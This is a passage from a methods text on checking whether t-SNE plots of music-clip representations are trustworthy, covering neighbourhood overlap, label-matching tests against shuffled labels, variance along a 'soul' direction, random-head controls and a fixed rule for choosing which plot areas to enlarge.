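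The next step is to measure how well each plot preserves neighbourhoods. If $N_k(i)$ contains the $k$ nearest neighbours of clip $i$ in the representation and $M_k(i)$ its $k$ nearest neighbours on the plot, the average overlap is

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|N_k(i)\cap M_k(i)|.$$

With 930 clips and $k=10$, a random arrangement would score about 0.01. A score of 0.4 would be far better, but six of a typical clip's ten neighbours on the plot would still not be among its ten nearest in the representation. Researchers could print the clips with the lowest individual scores in grey and leave them out of any labelled area.

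Whether neighbouring clips share musical qualities is a separate question, best answered in the original space, where t-SNE has not distorted the distances. For each clip, researchers find the ten nearest clips by other artists and count how many share its label. The labels should come from people and should not have been used as training targets. Excluding clips by the same artist matters a great deal in GTZAN, where the clip nearest to one by Robert Johnson is likely to be another of his.

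They then shuffle the labels and count the matches again, perhaps a thousand times. With ten equally common genres, shuffled labels match about 10% of the time. Shuffling labels between whole artists is better than shuffling them between single clips, because all 17 Robert Johnson clips then keep a common label and the spread of chance results is more realistic. If the true labels match 45% of the time and no shuffle exceeds 16%, the representation clearly puts related music together.

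Listening data can serve the same purpose. *Multi-objective Hyper-parameter Optimization of Behavioral Song Embeddings* (2022) compared how often two songs occur together in people's listening sequences with how often they would by chance. This exposed false neighbours, such as the Beatles' "Ob-La-Di, Ob-La-Da" for Nirvana's "Smells Like Teen Spirit". The paper used the share of false neighbours among each song's nearest 100 as a warning sign when tuning its representations. These came from listening behaviour, but the same check would work for audio.

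Neighbour tests cannot reveal how strong the groups are, since adding a constant to the squared distances leaves every neighbour in place. For that, researchers need the silhouette in the original space, or a direct measure of how much of the distance a factor accounts for. If $u$ is the soul direction, scaled to length one, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the representations, the share of the average squared distance between clips that lies along $u$ is

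$$\frac{u^\top\Sigma u}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}.$$

In a block of 256 numbers, an average direction accounts for 0.4% of the distance. If soul accounted for 2%, that would be five times the average, but 98% of the distance would still come from other things.

The most important control for the overlay is to compare how often true neighbours share their strongest topic under the trained head and under a hundred random ones. Researchers first subtract the average representation, because the music network's activations are never negative and a random head would otherwise tend to give most clips the same few topics. They also adjust each random head's constants until each topic is the strongest about as often as with the trained head.

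If the trained head does no better, the geometry alone accounts for the smoothness of the labels. The head may even do worse while predicting its factors accurately, if the clips vary little along the directions of those factors. If it does clearly better, it uses directions that matter more than most for the arrangement of the clips.

A second control repeats the listening test with swapped terms, this time for whole regions of the plot. If listeners rate the true and swapped terms about the same, the original plot was persuasive mainly because the terms in each list fit together.

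Researchers should fix a rule for choosing which areas to enlarge before they see any terms. If one area in five looks sensible by luck, a plot with 20 possible areas will contain four such areas on average, and researchers could fill a figure with those alone. A simple rule is to draw nine clips at random and enlarge the area around each until it holds 20 clips. Each pane would then show the strongest terms with their predicted weights, but only for factors that the head predicts well on new songs. The figure would include all nine panes, even any whose terms make no sense.
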